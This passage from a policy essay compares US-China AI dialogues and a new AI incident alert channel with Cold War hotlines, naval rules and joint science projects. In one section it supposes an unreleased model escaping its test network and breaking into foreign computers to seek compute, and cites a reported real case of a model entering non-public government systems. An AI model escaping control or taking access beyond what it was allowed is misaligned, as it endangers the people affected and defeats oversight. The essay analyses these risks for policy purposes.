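The nearest AI counterpart to Pugwash's bilateral meetings is the dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 rounds since October 2019, about two a year. Brookings (2025) names Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden, as head of the American delegation. By 2024 the teams had been meeting in neutral countries with funding from two private foundations, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). They have published glossaries, reports and proposals.

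The most detailed proposals appear in an exchange of essays that begins with Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Sisson divides an AI-related crisis into its cause, the machine's action, the harm and the injured state's response. The cause could be a software fault or a government's deliberate use of a system. Since nobody can calculate how likely such crises are, Sisson suggests that the two countries might instead count the scenarios they can foresee, or begin with the systems closest to deployment.

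Kahl's reply proposes more concrete measures. The two militaries would tell each other about exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms and afterwards share what they learned about safety. They would exchange principles and documents on testing, but no code. They would agree on how to communicate when a system does something unintended, and promise never to fake official messages with AI. When their ships or aircraft met in peacetime, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons. They would pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command.

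Almost all of this is coordination. Kahl admits that the openness needed to check an agreement could expose weaknesses to spies. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese delegates, adds that human control is often only formal. In an essay for Xiao and colleagues' collection, Sun calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and advises against rushing into technical cooperation on military AI, but thinks discussing the ethics of AI could help build mutual trust.

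The dialogue's effect on official policy is uncertain. The two governments opened their own AI talks in May 2024, and China-US Focus says that unofficial dialogues had laid an important foundation for them. The unofficial talks came first, but that doesn't show that they caused the official ones. In a June 2026 essay, Sun proposed extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems. Five months later, if Bessent's account is right, Trump and Xi extended it to major military operations. Someone in either government may have read the essay, but this was also an obvious next step that officials could have thought of themselves.

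### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together mainly computer scientists to discuss the most capable AI systems, whether or not armed forces use them. IDAIS lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, signed the first three statements. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won the Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed those from Beijing and Venice. The co-organiser's page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, also lists Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner.

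The Oxford statement called for global action on AI safety. In Beijing the scientists named specific "red lines" that developers should not cross, which would rule out systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The Venice statement dealt with enforcement. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, it proposed that developers show their national authorities that a system will not cross these lines, while an international body coordinates standards and countries might refuse market access to those who do not comply. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asks for emergency planning and independent research on verification. In Shanghai the scientists turned to misalignment, the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and again urged countries to cooperate.

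Few, if any, of these requests appear in agreements between nuclear-armed states, and no treaty contains the red lines. The signers have the scientific standing that Pugwash had, but they are asking states to give up far more than the right to build defences that might not have worked anyway. The request for research on verification may be the most useful. Scientists from rival countries could begin that work themselves, as the seismologists did, although they would need their governments' permission to test any method on a real military system.

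### The nuclear security dialogue near Beijing

On 28 and 29 July 2026, American and Chinese experts met at a training centre outside Beijing to discuss how to protect nuclear material and facilities. Barack Obama and Hu Jintao had agreed in 2011 to build the centre together, and it opened in 2016. The hosts were the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, and the Chinese state centre that runs the site. NTI says that experts from research centres and technical institutes have held this dialogue several times since 2018, while rivalry has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security.

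Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, reports that the participants saw uses for AI in tracking nuclear material and in testing a facility's defences against realistic threats. They also worried about AI-driven cyberattacks, machine errors and staff who rely too much on the software. They agreed that humans must stay in the loop at every stage of using AI in nuclear facilities, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency needs money and authority to govern it. Both delegations insisted that nuclear facilities should be off limits to military strikes.

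The rule on human involvement covers every stage, so it goes further than what Biden and Xi affirmed. But it concerns the protection of facilities, so military planners can accept it without giving up an advantage. The dialogue's next chance to affect official policy is in 2027, when states will review the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. Until then, its most visible connection with policy is the building, which the two governments provided when relations were better.

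### Who takes part and who listens

People who travel abroad to discuss restraint usually favour it already, so their agreement may be weak evidence of what their governments would accept. Pugwash conferences were sometimes an exception. At one in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defences while a Soviet military official argued against them, and the dispute caught the attention of leaders in Moscow. The AI talks seem to have fewer participants like that official. Sun describes unofficial dialogue as work for think tanks, scholars and retired officers, and Kahl led the American delegation after he had left the Pentagon.

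The organisers reply that they leave out serving officials deliberately. Thorpe argues that when relations are bad, any official meeting can become part of the wider dispute, even one on an unrelated subject. This explains why private experts should meet, but someone still has to persuade the officers who buy and operate military AI.

Chinese and Russian experts may not be able to speak freely in unofficial talks. The Soviet government chose its delegates to the Pugwash conferences and watched them, and one participant worked for the KGB. American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while Soviet hardliners suspected it of serving the West, according to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019) in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. They add that China's government also controlled its delegation, and that in the early 1960s the State Department barred some American government advisers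 from separate talks with Soviet scientists.

Government control made the Soviet delegates less candid, but it also meant that officials monitoring the meetings learned the American case against missile defences, which the KGB man could have reported to the leadership. The same may be true in China. An independent Chinese scientist might speak more openly than an employee of the state nuclear security centre but have much less influence in Beijing. Foreigners at these meetings will therefore probably learn less about China's real plans than they would like, but they may still find it worthwhile to explain their own concerns.

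The effects of unofficial talks are hard to prove, even when the talks succeed. Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the records are still secret, and those who write about the talks often took part in them. In 1972 the head of the Soviet Pugwash group credited it with contributing to six treaties, but he was asking his government for continued support. Researchers also tend to study the famous successes, so it is unclear how many dialogues achieved nothing. Rotblat said in 1958 that the fact of meeting was as important as the subject, and Xiao likewise argues that the AI talks are valuable because they reduce misunderstanding. That may be right, but it is hard to confirm because misunderstandings that were avoided leave no evidence.

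Comparisons with the cold war may also make the AI talks look more promising than they are. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, notes that contacts between Soviet and American scientists were especially important because they were so rare, whereas Chinese and Americans have many other ways to meet. Soviet leaders also respected scientists enough to give them privileged access, and Evangelista doesn't know whether China's leaders do. According to *China US launch AI dialogue*, the views of Chinese experts, including Xiao, help shape the domestic debate but are not official policy. Velikhov could take a proposal to his government on a Friday and have permission by Monday. There is little sign that any of the AI experts in these dialogues, Chinese or American, could do the same.

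## Official talks, hotlines and rules of conduct

Only a government can commit to staffing a hotline at all hours or order its warships to keep their distance from a rival's fleet. The United States and the Soviet Union made both kinds of commitment during the Cold War, though they agreed on little else. The United States and China are now trying to make similar commitments for AI.

### The hotline of 1963

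During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled giving his urgent coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to connect their capitals directly. The link used teleprinters and a cable running through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each leader wrote in his own language and the other side translated, which left a written record and gave both sides a little time to think. Each government promised to deliver any message promptly to its leader, and operators tested the line every hour.

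The hotline was first put to serious use in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages in less than a week. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that American carrier aircraft were flying towards it only to investigate. Soviet crews nearby could see the aircraft taking off but could not tell why. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance. In 1979 Leonid Brezhnev used it to tell Jimmy Carter that the Afghan government had invited Soviet troops into the country, which Carter did not believe.

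In 1987 the two countries agreed to add two permanently staffed offices, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange routine notices, such as those about missile tests. On 21 November 2024 Russia used them to warn the United States, about half an hour ahead, that it would fire a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads, and the United States was arming Ukraine at the time. The two governments had very little trust left in each other, but Russia still sent the notice, probably because both offices had decades of practice and neither side wanted American officers to misread the launch.

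States that have a hotline don't always use it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, killing nobody. Pakistan complained that India had not immediately used the hotline between their armies to report the launch, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. In May 2025, however, senior officers used the same hotline to arrange the ceasefire that ended four days of fighting.

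### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their crews often behaved recklessly. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. The two navies negotiated an agreement, which the American navy secretary, John Warner, and the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, signed in Moscow in May 1972.

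Under the agreement, ships must stay out of each other's formations, and a ship watching another must keep far enough away not to hinder it. Crews may not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships or pretend to attack them. Ships signal their intentions with agreed codes, and each side announces dangerous exercises several days in advance. The navies set no minimum distance, which would have been easy to measure but also easy to dispute, and they did not include submerged submarines.

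Officers from the two navies met every year to review the incidents since their last meeting, using photographs and charts. Between meetings, they sent complaints through naval attachés. Because naval officers judged sailors' conduct in private, a dangerous manoeuvre did not have to become a diplomatic dispute. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when most other military contacts between the two countries stopped.

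By the US Navy's count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 between mid-1982 and mid-1983. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, who studied the agreement in the 1980s, considered it a quiet success. Outsiders cannot check the figures because the navy kept its records secret, and it may have changed what it counted as serious. Soviet captains were also gaining experience of the open ocean, which might explain the low figure for 1982–83. Relations were improving when the agreement was signed in 1972, but that can't explain the later figure, because by then the two countries were as hostile as they had been for twenty years. The agreement probably contributed to the fall, though nobody can say how much.

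It did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, because the governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

Rules like these could suit AI-controlled weapons better than the inspections that worked for missiles. An officer can see whether a drone ship has cut through his formation without knowing whether a person or a program chose its course. Both sides can film the encounter and keep their code secret. But such rules cannot cover a warning system or a targeting program, whose errors may stay hidden until someone acts on them.

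### Calls that went unanswered

The American and Chinese armed forces have weaker arrangements. A January 1998 agreement set up regular talks on safety at sea but contained no rules of conduct. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally, but for about twelve hours none of them would take his calls.

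Since then the two countries have set up a telephone link between their defence ministries. In 2014 they adopted non-binding rules for encounters at sea, and they later added rules for encounters in the air. China has often withheld these contacts when it objected to American actions. It cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The talks resumed after Biden and Xi met that November.

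Part of the explanation may be that Chinese officers need permission from the party leadership before they can discuss a crisis with foreigners. Another possible reason is that China objects to the American patrols themselves. Chinese officials have compared safety rules for such patrols to a seat belt that encourages a speeding driver. Soviet admirals had less reason to see safety rules this way, because their ships followed American fleets around the world and ran the same risks.

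A channel for AI could run into both problems. Officials may hesitate to admit an accident before their leaders have decided what to say, and China may stop answering if it wants to punish the United States over Taiwan or computer chips.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second round. Biden and Xi made their promise on nuclear weapons six months later, at a summit rather than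 in these talks.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the first of their three meetings that year up to November. On 20 September, their officials discussed AI in New York, where they had met mainly to talk about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names the participants as Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer. Diplomats and security officials had held the earlier talks in Geneva. China's Commerce Ministry described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

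At the New York meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents that affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. Beijing accepted within a week, and after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents.

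*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while China calls it the AI Dialogue and promises the exchange "in November". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but many researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. An official could therefore easily assume that a channel for "SI" incidents doesn't cover a faulty drone.

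The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the Chinese statement on the summit gave few details. Neither side has explained how the memorandum would relate to the AI channel, though an incident such as a malfunctioning military drone could plausibly fall under either.

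In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) notes that the channel and the dialogue include no means of enforcement or verification and would leave the balance of AI power as it is. She therefore sees them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. The 1963 hotline, too, would have met only this modest standard. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that when Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

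### The November round

It is unclear whether the round due in November took place. On 6 November Bessent and Greer spoke by video with He Lifeng. The official Chinese account of the call, published by Xinhua's Chinese-language service, mentions trade and China's "serious concern" about recent American economic restrictions, but not AI. Four days after the call, Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

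EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, but it does not mention a separate AI meeting. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the next round as set for November, alongside an essay in which Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system.

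The governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November exchange, met quietly, or let the date pass. If officials did meet, nobody has published a list of participants. Bessent's account of an agreement on human involvement in military decisions covers the leaders' discussion and does not establish whether the officials held their round. The next public opportunity is a meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

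By then the trade dispute may have made the talks harder. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. AsiaOne also quotes Bessent as saying that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Placing the AI talks under the trade consultations gives them regular access to senior officials who can decide quickly. But it also makes the talks easy to suspend in a tariff dispute and excludes the officers who operate military AI.

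### One accident, step by step

The table compares the AI channel, as far as the two governments have described it in public, with the two cold war arrangements.

| | Hotline (1963) | Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | AI incident channel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who handles messages** | Operators on duty day and night | Naval attachés and naval staffs | Not announced |
| **What to report** | Whatever a leader thinks urgent | Breaches of listed rules, and dangerous exercises in advance | "Incidents", without a definition |
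| **What the recipient must do** | Deliver the message promptly to the leader | Examine the incident with the other navy | Not announced |
| **Who reviews how it works** | No regular review | Both navies, once a year | Not announced |

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model overnight. The model escapes its test network and, while looking for more computing power, breaks into a Chinese electricity company's computers, some of which also serve a missile base. Such an accident is plausible. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal company exercise in June 2026.

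Suppose engineers in California notice that their company's AI model has gained unauthorised access to outside computers. They first have to decide whether to tell their own government, and officials in Washington then have to decide whether this is an incident at all. The model has damaged nothing so far, and the company may not know that the computers serve a missile base. If the threshold for an alert is physical damage, Washington will say nothing to Beijing. If the threshold is any unauthorised access, the channel may soon fill with trivial reports that nobody reads. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary published before the November round by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the two countries to agree first on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control.

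An American official who decides to send an alert needs to know where it will go. He Lifeng's trade staff could receive it within minutes and still not know whom to call in the rocket force. By then, the officers at the missile base may have found the intruder themselves. If so, they will be asking whether the United States is preparing to attack, and they will need an answer before anyone in Beijing has finished translating the alert.

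The American official must also decide how much to disclose. A bare apology reveals nothing, but a hostile government would also readily send one. Suppose the Chinese think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and that the United States would apologize in 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks. By Bayes' rule, an apology raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 60%. A better message would list the computers the model is using and explain how to lock it out, because an attacker would rarely want to share that information. If the United States would send this message in 70% of accidents and 10% of attacks, the probability of an accident rises to about 88%. The Chinese would still have to check that the list was complete, since an attacker might reveal some of the computers to keep access to others.

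Those are also the details the company and the American intelligence agencies would most like to keep secret, because they show what the model can do and which weaknesses it found. Unless the governments agree beforehand on what an alert must contain, lawyers will probably remove everything from it except the apology.

Silence would be worse. If China expects at least an apology after 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks, and nothing arrives, its estimate of the probability that the event was an accident falls from 50% to 20%. Before the channel existed, Chinese officials would have read much less into American silence. A badly run channel can therefore do harm by creating an expectation that a tired official may fail to meet.

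Neither side has to take any particular action after the alert. China could demand that the company shut the model down, and the United States might refuse until its engineers had studied the fault. Other questions in the Chinese commentary are how quickly each country must report, what information it must share and what happens if it does not report. According to EconoTimes' summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche argues that one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack unless both sides share criteria for alerts and an understanding of how to respond.

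The governments could start by naming the two offices, testing the line every day and rehearsing one invented accident, which would expose many of the gaps without revealing anything about a real system. A yearly review, like that of the two navies, could then use real cases to adjust the threshold. The Chinese commentary similarly argues that without reports, there are no recorded cases from which to learn how these accidents develop.

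### Longer lists of measures

Researchers have published broader lists of confidence-building measures for AI. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the naval agreement of 1972, to govern how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces. They also considered marking autonomous vehicles so that other crews could recognise them, keeping the vehicles out of certain areas, and banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

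Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues drew up a different list in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), after a workshop that OpenAI held with a research group at Berkeley. It includes crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models and their limits, labels that identify AI-generated content, joint exercises in which people try to make a system fail, and shared data and tests. Companies could carry out many of these measures themselves, which may explain why the list has less to do with ships and weapons.

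The American and Chinese governments have taken up hotlines and incident reports, and Bessent expects them to discuss tests. They have not announced any rules for autonomous ships or aircraft, although both countries are building them for use in the same waters. Kahl proposed some rules in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. This gap matters more to nuclear risk than most of the others because a collision between two drone ships near Taiwan would involve the armed forces immediately, while a misbehaving chatbot might never involve them.

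### Talks among more countries

Russia and China held consultations on military AI in Beijing in early 2024. According to the Russian foreign ministry, the delegations compared their doctrines, found their approaches close and agreed that they needed to coordinate in international forums. Such talks help the two countries vote together. Because Russia and China were already partners, the talks provide little evidence about whether dialogue can reduce distrust between adversaries.

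The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, meet regularly to discuss doctrine and risk. These meetings would be well suited to comparing what each country means by human control, because the participants work on nuclear weapons. But Russia has accepted none of the existing statements on human control, so the five have no common one. Their best-known joint result is a January 2022 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats.

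Support from the United States and China has declined over a series of summits on responsible military AI. In The Hague in February 2023, both countries endorsed a call to action, while Israel attended without endorsing it and the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the text and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their rivals go ahead. The later texts were more detailed than the first, so the refusals may partly reflect that the question had become more serious.

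The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France launched on 9 November 2026, also covers civilian AI companies. The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, reports that six countries and ten companies signed. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States and China did not sign, although the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did.

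The United States has preferred smaller groups of its own. The Chinese news site Jiemian reported on 16 November that Mao Ning, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles when reporters asked about a declaration on AI that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It describes its talks with Washington as useful but does not treat them as a substitute for the UN, where it can expect support from many developing countries that it lacks when negotiating alone with the stronger AI power.

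### Does transparency favour the stronger side?

Chinese strategists have long argued that openness is easier for stronger states. A state with thousands of warheads can reveal many of them and still deter an attack, but a state with a few hundred relies partly on its enemy not knowing where they are. On this view, the weaker state should keep its capabilities vague but make its intentions clear, for example by promising not to use nuclear weapons first.

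The argument applies readily to AI. When he proposed the alert system, Bessent said that the world's "No. 1" and "No. 2" AI powers should move from opacity to transparency. To a Chinese official this can sound like the leader asking the runner-up to reveal its capabilities. An accident report shows how a system fails, and the country with better engineers can do more with that information. The United States is also restricting the chips China can buy while asking for openness, and evidence of what Chinese laboratories achieve with inferior chips would help it make those restrictions more effective. The Chinese leadership has a domestic reason for caution as well. Lonergan notes that it treats AI partly as a question of the party's own security, and a model that escaped its developers' control inside China could embarrass it even if the balance of power were unaffected.

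The United States keeps secrets for much the same reasons, whatever its officials say about transparency. Those officials would be reluctant to tell Beijing that a targeting program had failed, because the Chinese armed forces might learn how to make it fail again.

The objection is convincing against broad disclosure, such as a list of every military AI system, but much weaker against notices of particular events. China itself notified the United States before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. The notice gave away little, because American satellites would have seen the launch anyway, and it avoided a dangerous misunderstanding. The stronger side might also have to disclose more. If American companies run more of the most capable models, they will probably have more of the accidents, so a rule that applies equally to both countries would require Washington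 to send most of the alerts.

Secrecy also has a disadvantage for the weaker side, since American planners who have to guess at China's military AI will probably overestimate it. China could reduce this risk by saying what its systems will not do near foreign forces, which reveals less than saying what they can do. The Soviet navy was weaker than the American one in most respects, yet it accepted rules of conduct under the 1972 agreement and kept its ships' technical secrets. A rule that lets both sides keep their code private would be easier for China to accept than joint development, where engineers have to show each other how the code works.

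## Joint civilian science

Rival states have let their engineers work together on spacecraft, a fusion reactor and nuclear power. The proposal's third premise is that such work gives each side evidence of the other's intentions and creates lasting contacts. The fourth is that the resulting trust leads to military restraint. If both are true, the countries' armed forces should have shown more restraint after the joint work, or at least the projects should have continued when relations worsened.

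### Apollo-Soyuz

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Alexei Kosygin agreed that an American and a Soviet spacecraft would meet in orbit. Existing docking systems had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other, so one country's craft would have had to take the passive role. The Soviet engineer Vladimir Syromyatnikov and the American engineer Caldwell Johnson led the design of a docking ring that could take either role. The two teams agreed on the dimensions of the rings and the forces they had to withstand, and then each built its own. The American ring used hydraulic cylinders to absorb the shock of contact, while the Soviet ring used an electromechanical system.

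The cabin atmospheres also differed. Apollo used nearly pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, and Soyuz used ordinary air. NASA built an airlock to connect the ships, and the Soviet side lowered the pressure in Soyuz so the crews could adapt faster. The ships docked on 17 July 1975. Two days later they separated and docked again, this time with the Soviet docking ring in the active role.

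Each side had to disclose what the other needed for a safe meeting, but little else. Soviet engineers explained how three cosmonauts had died in 1971, when a valve opened and the air escaped from their capsule. American astronauts visited the launch site at Baikonur, which the Soviet Union had kept closed to them. This was unusual openness for a secretive government, but it revealed nothing about its plans for war. The flight would also have brought the Soviet Union prestige even if its intentions were hostile.

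The Apollo-Soyuz flight of July 1975 did not lead to military restraint, even in space. In February 1976, the Soviet Union resumed the anti-satellite weapon tests it had paused in 1971. Gerald Ford ordered work on an American equivalent before he left office in January 1977. The two governments had discussed docking the American space shuttle with a Soviet space station, but dropped the plan as relations worsened. In 1982, Ronald Reagan let the 1972 space agreement expire in protest at martial law in Poland.

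Syromyatnikov kept improving the docking ring, and in 1995 the space shuttle used a later version to dock with the Russian station Mir. The American commander, Thomas Stafford, stayed friends with his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Leonov, and advised NASA on working with the Russians in the 1990s. The contacts were useful once politicians wanted to cooperate again, but they could not keep the programme going until then.

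### The space station after 2014 and 2022

The United States brought Russia into its space station project in 1993, partly to save money and partly to give Russian rocket engineers an alternative to working for countries such as Iran. It also used the offer of partnership and the threat of sanctions to press Russia over a contract to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them. Russia agreed to sell only finished engines and to follow international limits on missile exports.

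The International Space Station is probably the clearest case of joint civilian science leading to military restraint, but trust had little to do with it. Russia changed its export policy before the joint work began, in exchange for money and a place in the project. Later, Russia gained leverage over the United States. In 2000 Congress restricted payments to Russia for the station unless the president could certify that Russia was not helping Iran build missiles or weapons of mass destruction. In 2005 Congress made an exception because NASA was about to retire the shuttle and would need seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft.

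The United States and Russia kept operating the International Space Station together through two crises that ended much of their other cooperation. The Russian segment has engines that keep the station in orbit, and the American segment supplies most of the electricity. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contacts with the Russian government but exempted the station, which American astronauts could then reach only on Russian Soyuz spacecraft. After Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, the head of the Russian space agency, asked who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall onto the United States or Europe. A Soyuz still brought the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei home on schedule in March, and in July the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crews.

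The United States and Russia kept running the International Space Station together after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Dependence explains this better than trust does. Neither country could easily run the station alone, and people were living on it. The European Space Agency had worked with Russia for years on a Mars rover that was nearly ready to launch, but it ended that partnership within months of the invasion, at great expense. The scientists on the rover project presumably trusted each other as much as those on the station did.

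The station has also had no visible influence on Russia's armed forces. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and the debris forced the seven people on the station, two of them Russian, to take shelter in their capsules. Russians and Americans had lived together in orbit for 21 years, but this had evidently not given the Russian space agency the power to stop a test that endangered its own cosmonauts. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. It is hard to point to a military decision that the station changed, though relations might have been worse without it.

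### ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France, built to show that nuclear fusion, the merging of light atoms, can release more energy than it takes to start. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed international work on fusion at their Geneva meeting in 1985. Evgeny Velikhov, who later helped arrange the seismic stations near Semipalatinsk, had promoted the idea. ITER's members are now the European Union, the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and South Korea. France takes part through the EU, as Britain did until Brexit, so the project has brought together more nuclear-armed states than any other large scientific collaboration.

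Magnetic fusion suits joint research between rivals because it has little direct military use and commercial use was always decades away. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had largely declassified their research by 1958. In 1969, a year after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, a team of British physicists took a laser to Moscow to measure the temperature inside a Soviet fusion machine. Western scientists had doubted the Soviet results, but the British measurements confirmed them, and laboratories around the world switched to the Soviet design. The visit made Soviet fusion data more credible but gave the West no information about Soviet military plans.

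ITER's members contribute mostly by manufacturing parts at home. Europe pays for about 45% of construction and the other six members for about 9% each. Every member wanted its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they sometimes split the work on a single component. South Korea and Europe, for example, each make some of the nine sections of the steel vessel that will hold the hot gas. Some sections arrived with edges too uneven to weld as planned, and engineers also found cracks in the cooling pipes of a nearby shield. Members must also share what they invent for the project.

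When the members signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and operation to begin in 2016. In 2024 the organisation announced that research would begin in 2034 and the reactor would first run on its full fuel mixture in 2039. The cost now exceeds €20 billion, though nobody can calculate it exactly because members contribute components. The way they divided the work doesn't explain all of this, since nobody had built such a machine before, but an AI project on this timetable would be obsolete long before it opened.

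Like the space station, ITER has kept Russia as a partner. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and the reactor needed a ring-shaped magnet, nine metres across, that only Russia had made. A Russian ship left St Petersburg with the magnet in November 2022. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024. It had worked with Soviet physicists since the 1960s, but Russia was not a member, and the laboratory could run without Russia.

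The ITER fusion project has continued despite fighting between its members, though it has not prevented that fighting. In June 2020, at least 20 Indian and four Chinese soldiers died in a clash on the two countries' disputed border. Six weeks later, ITER's members, including India and China, celebrated the start of the reactor's assembly.

### Atoms for Peace

The projects above shared technology with limited use in weapons. Dwight Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace plan, which he proposed at the United Nations in December 1953, was riskier. The nuclear powers would give uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. Eisenhower hoped the contributions would leave the Soviet Union with less material for bombs. The American stockpile was larger, so the United States could more easily give some away.

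That part of the plan failed. Neither superpower gave up enough uranium to matter, and the American arsenal grew from a little over 1,000 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960. The United States instead exported research reactors, trained foreign scientists and published previously secret work, including the chemistry of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that spreading reactors would also spread the material for bombs. The plan did produce the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities.

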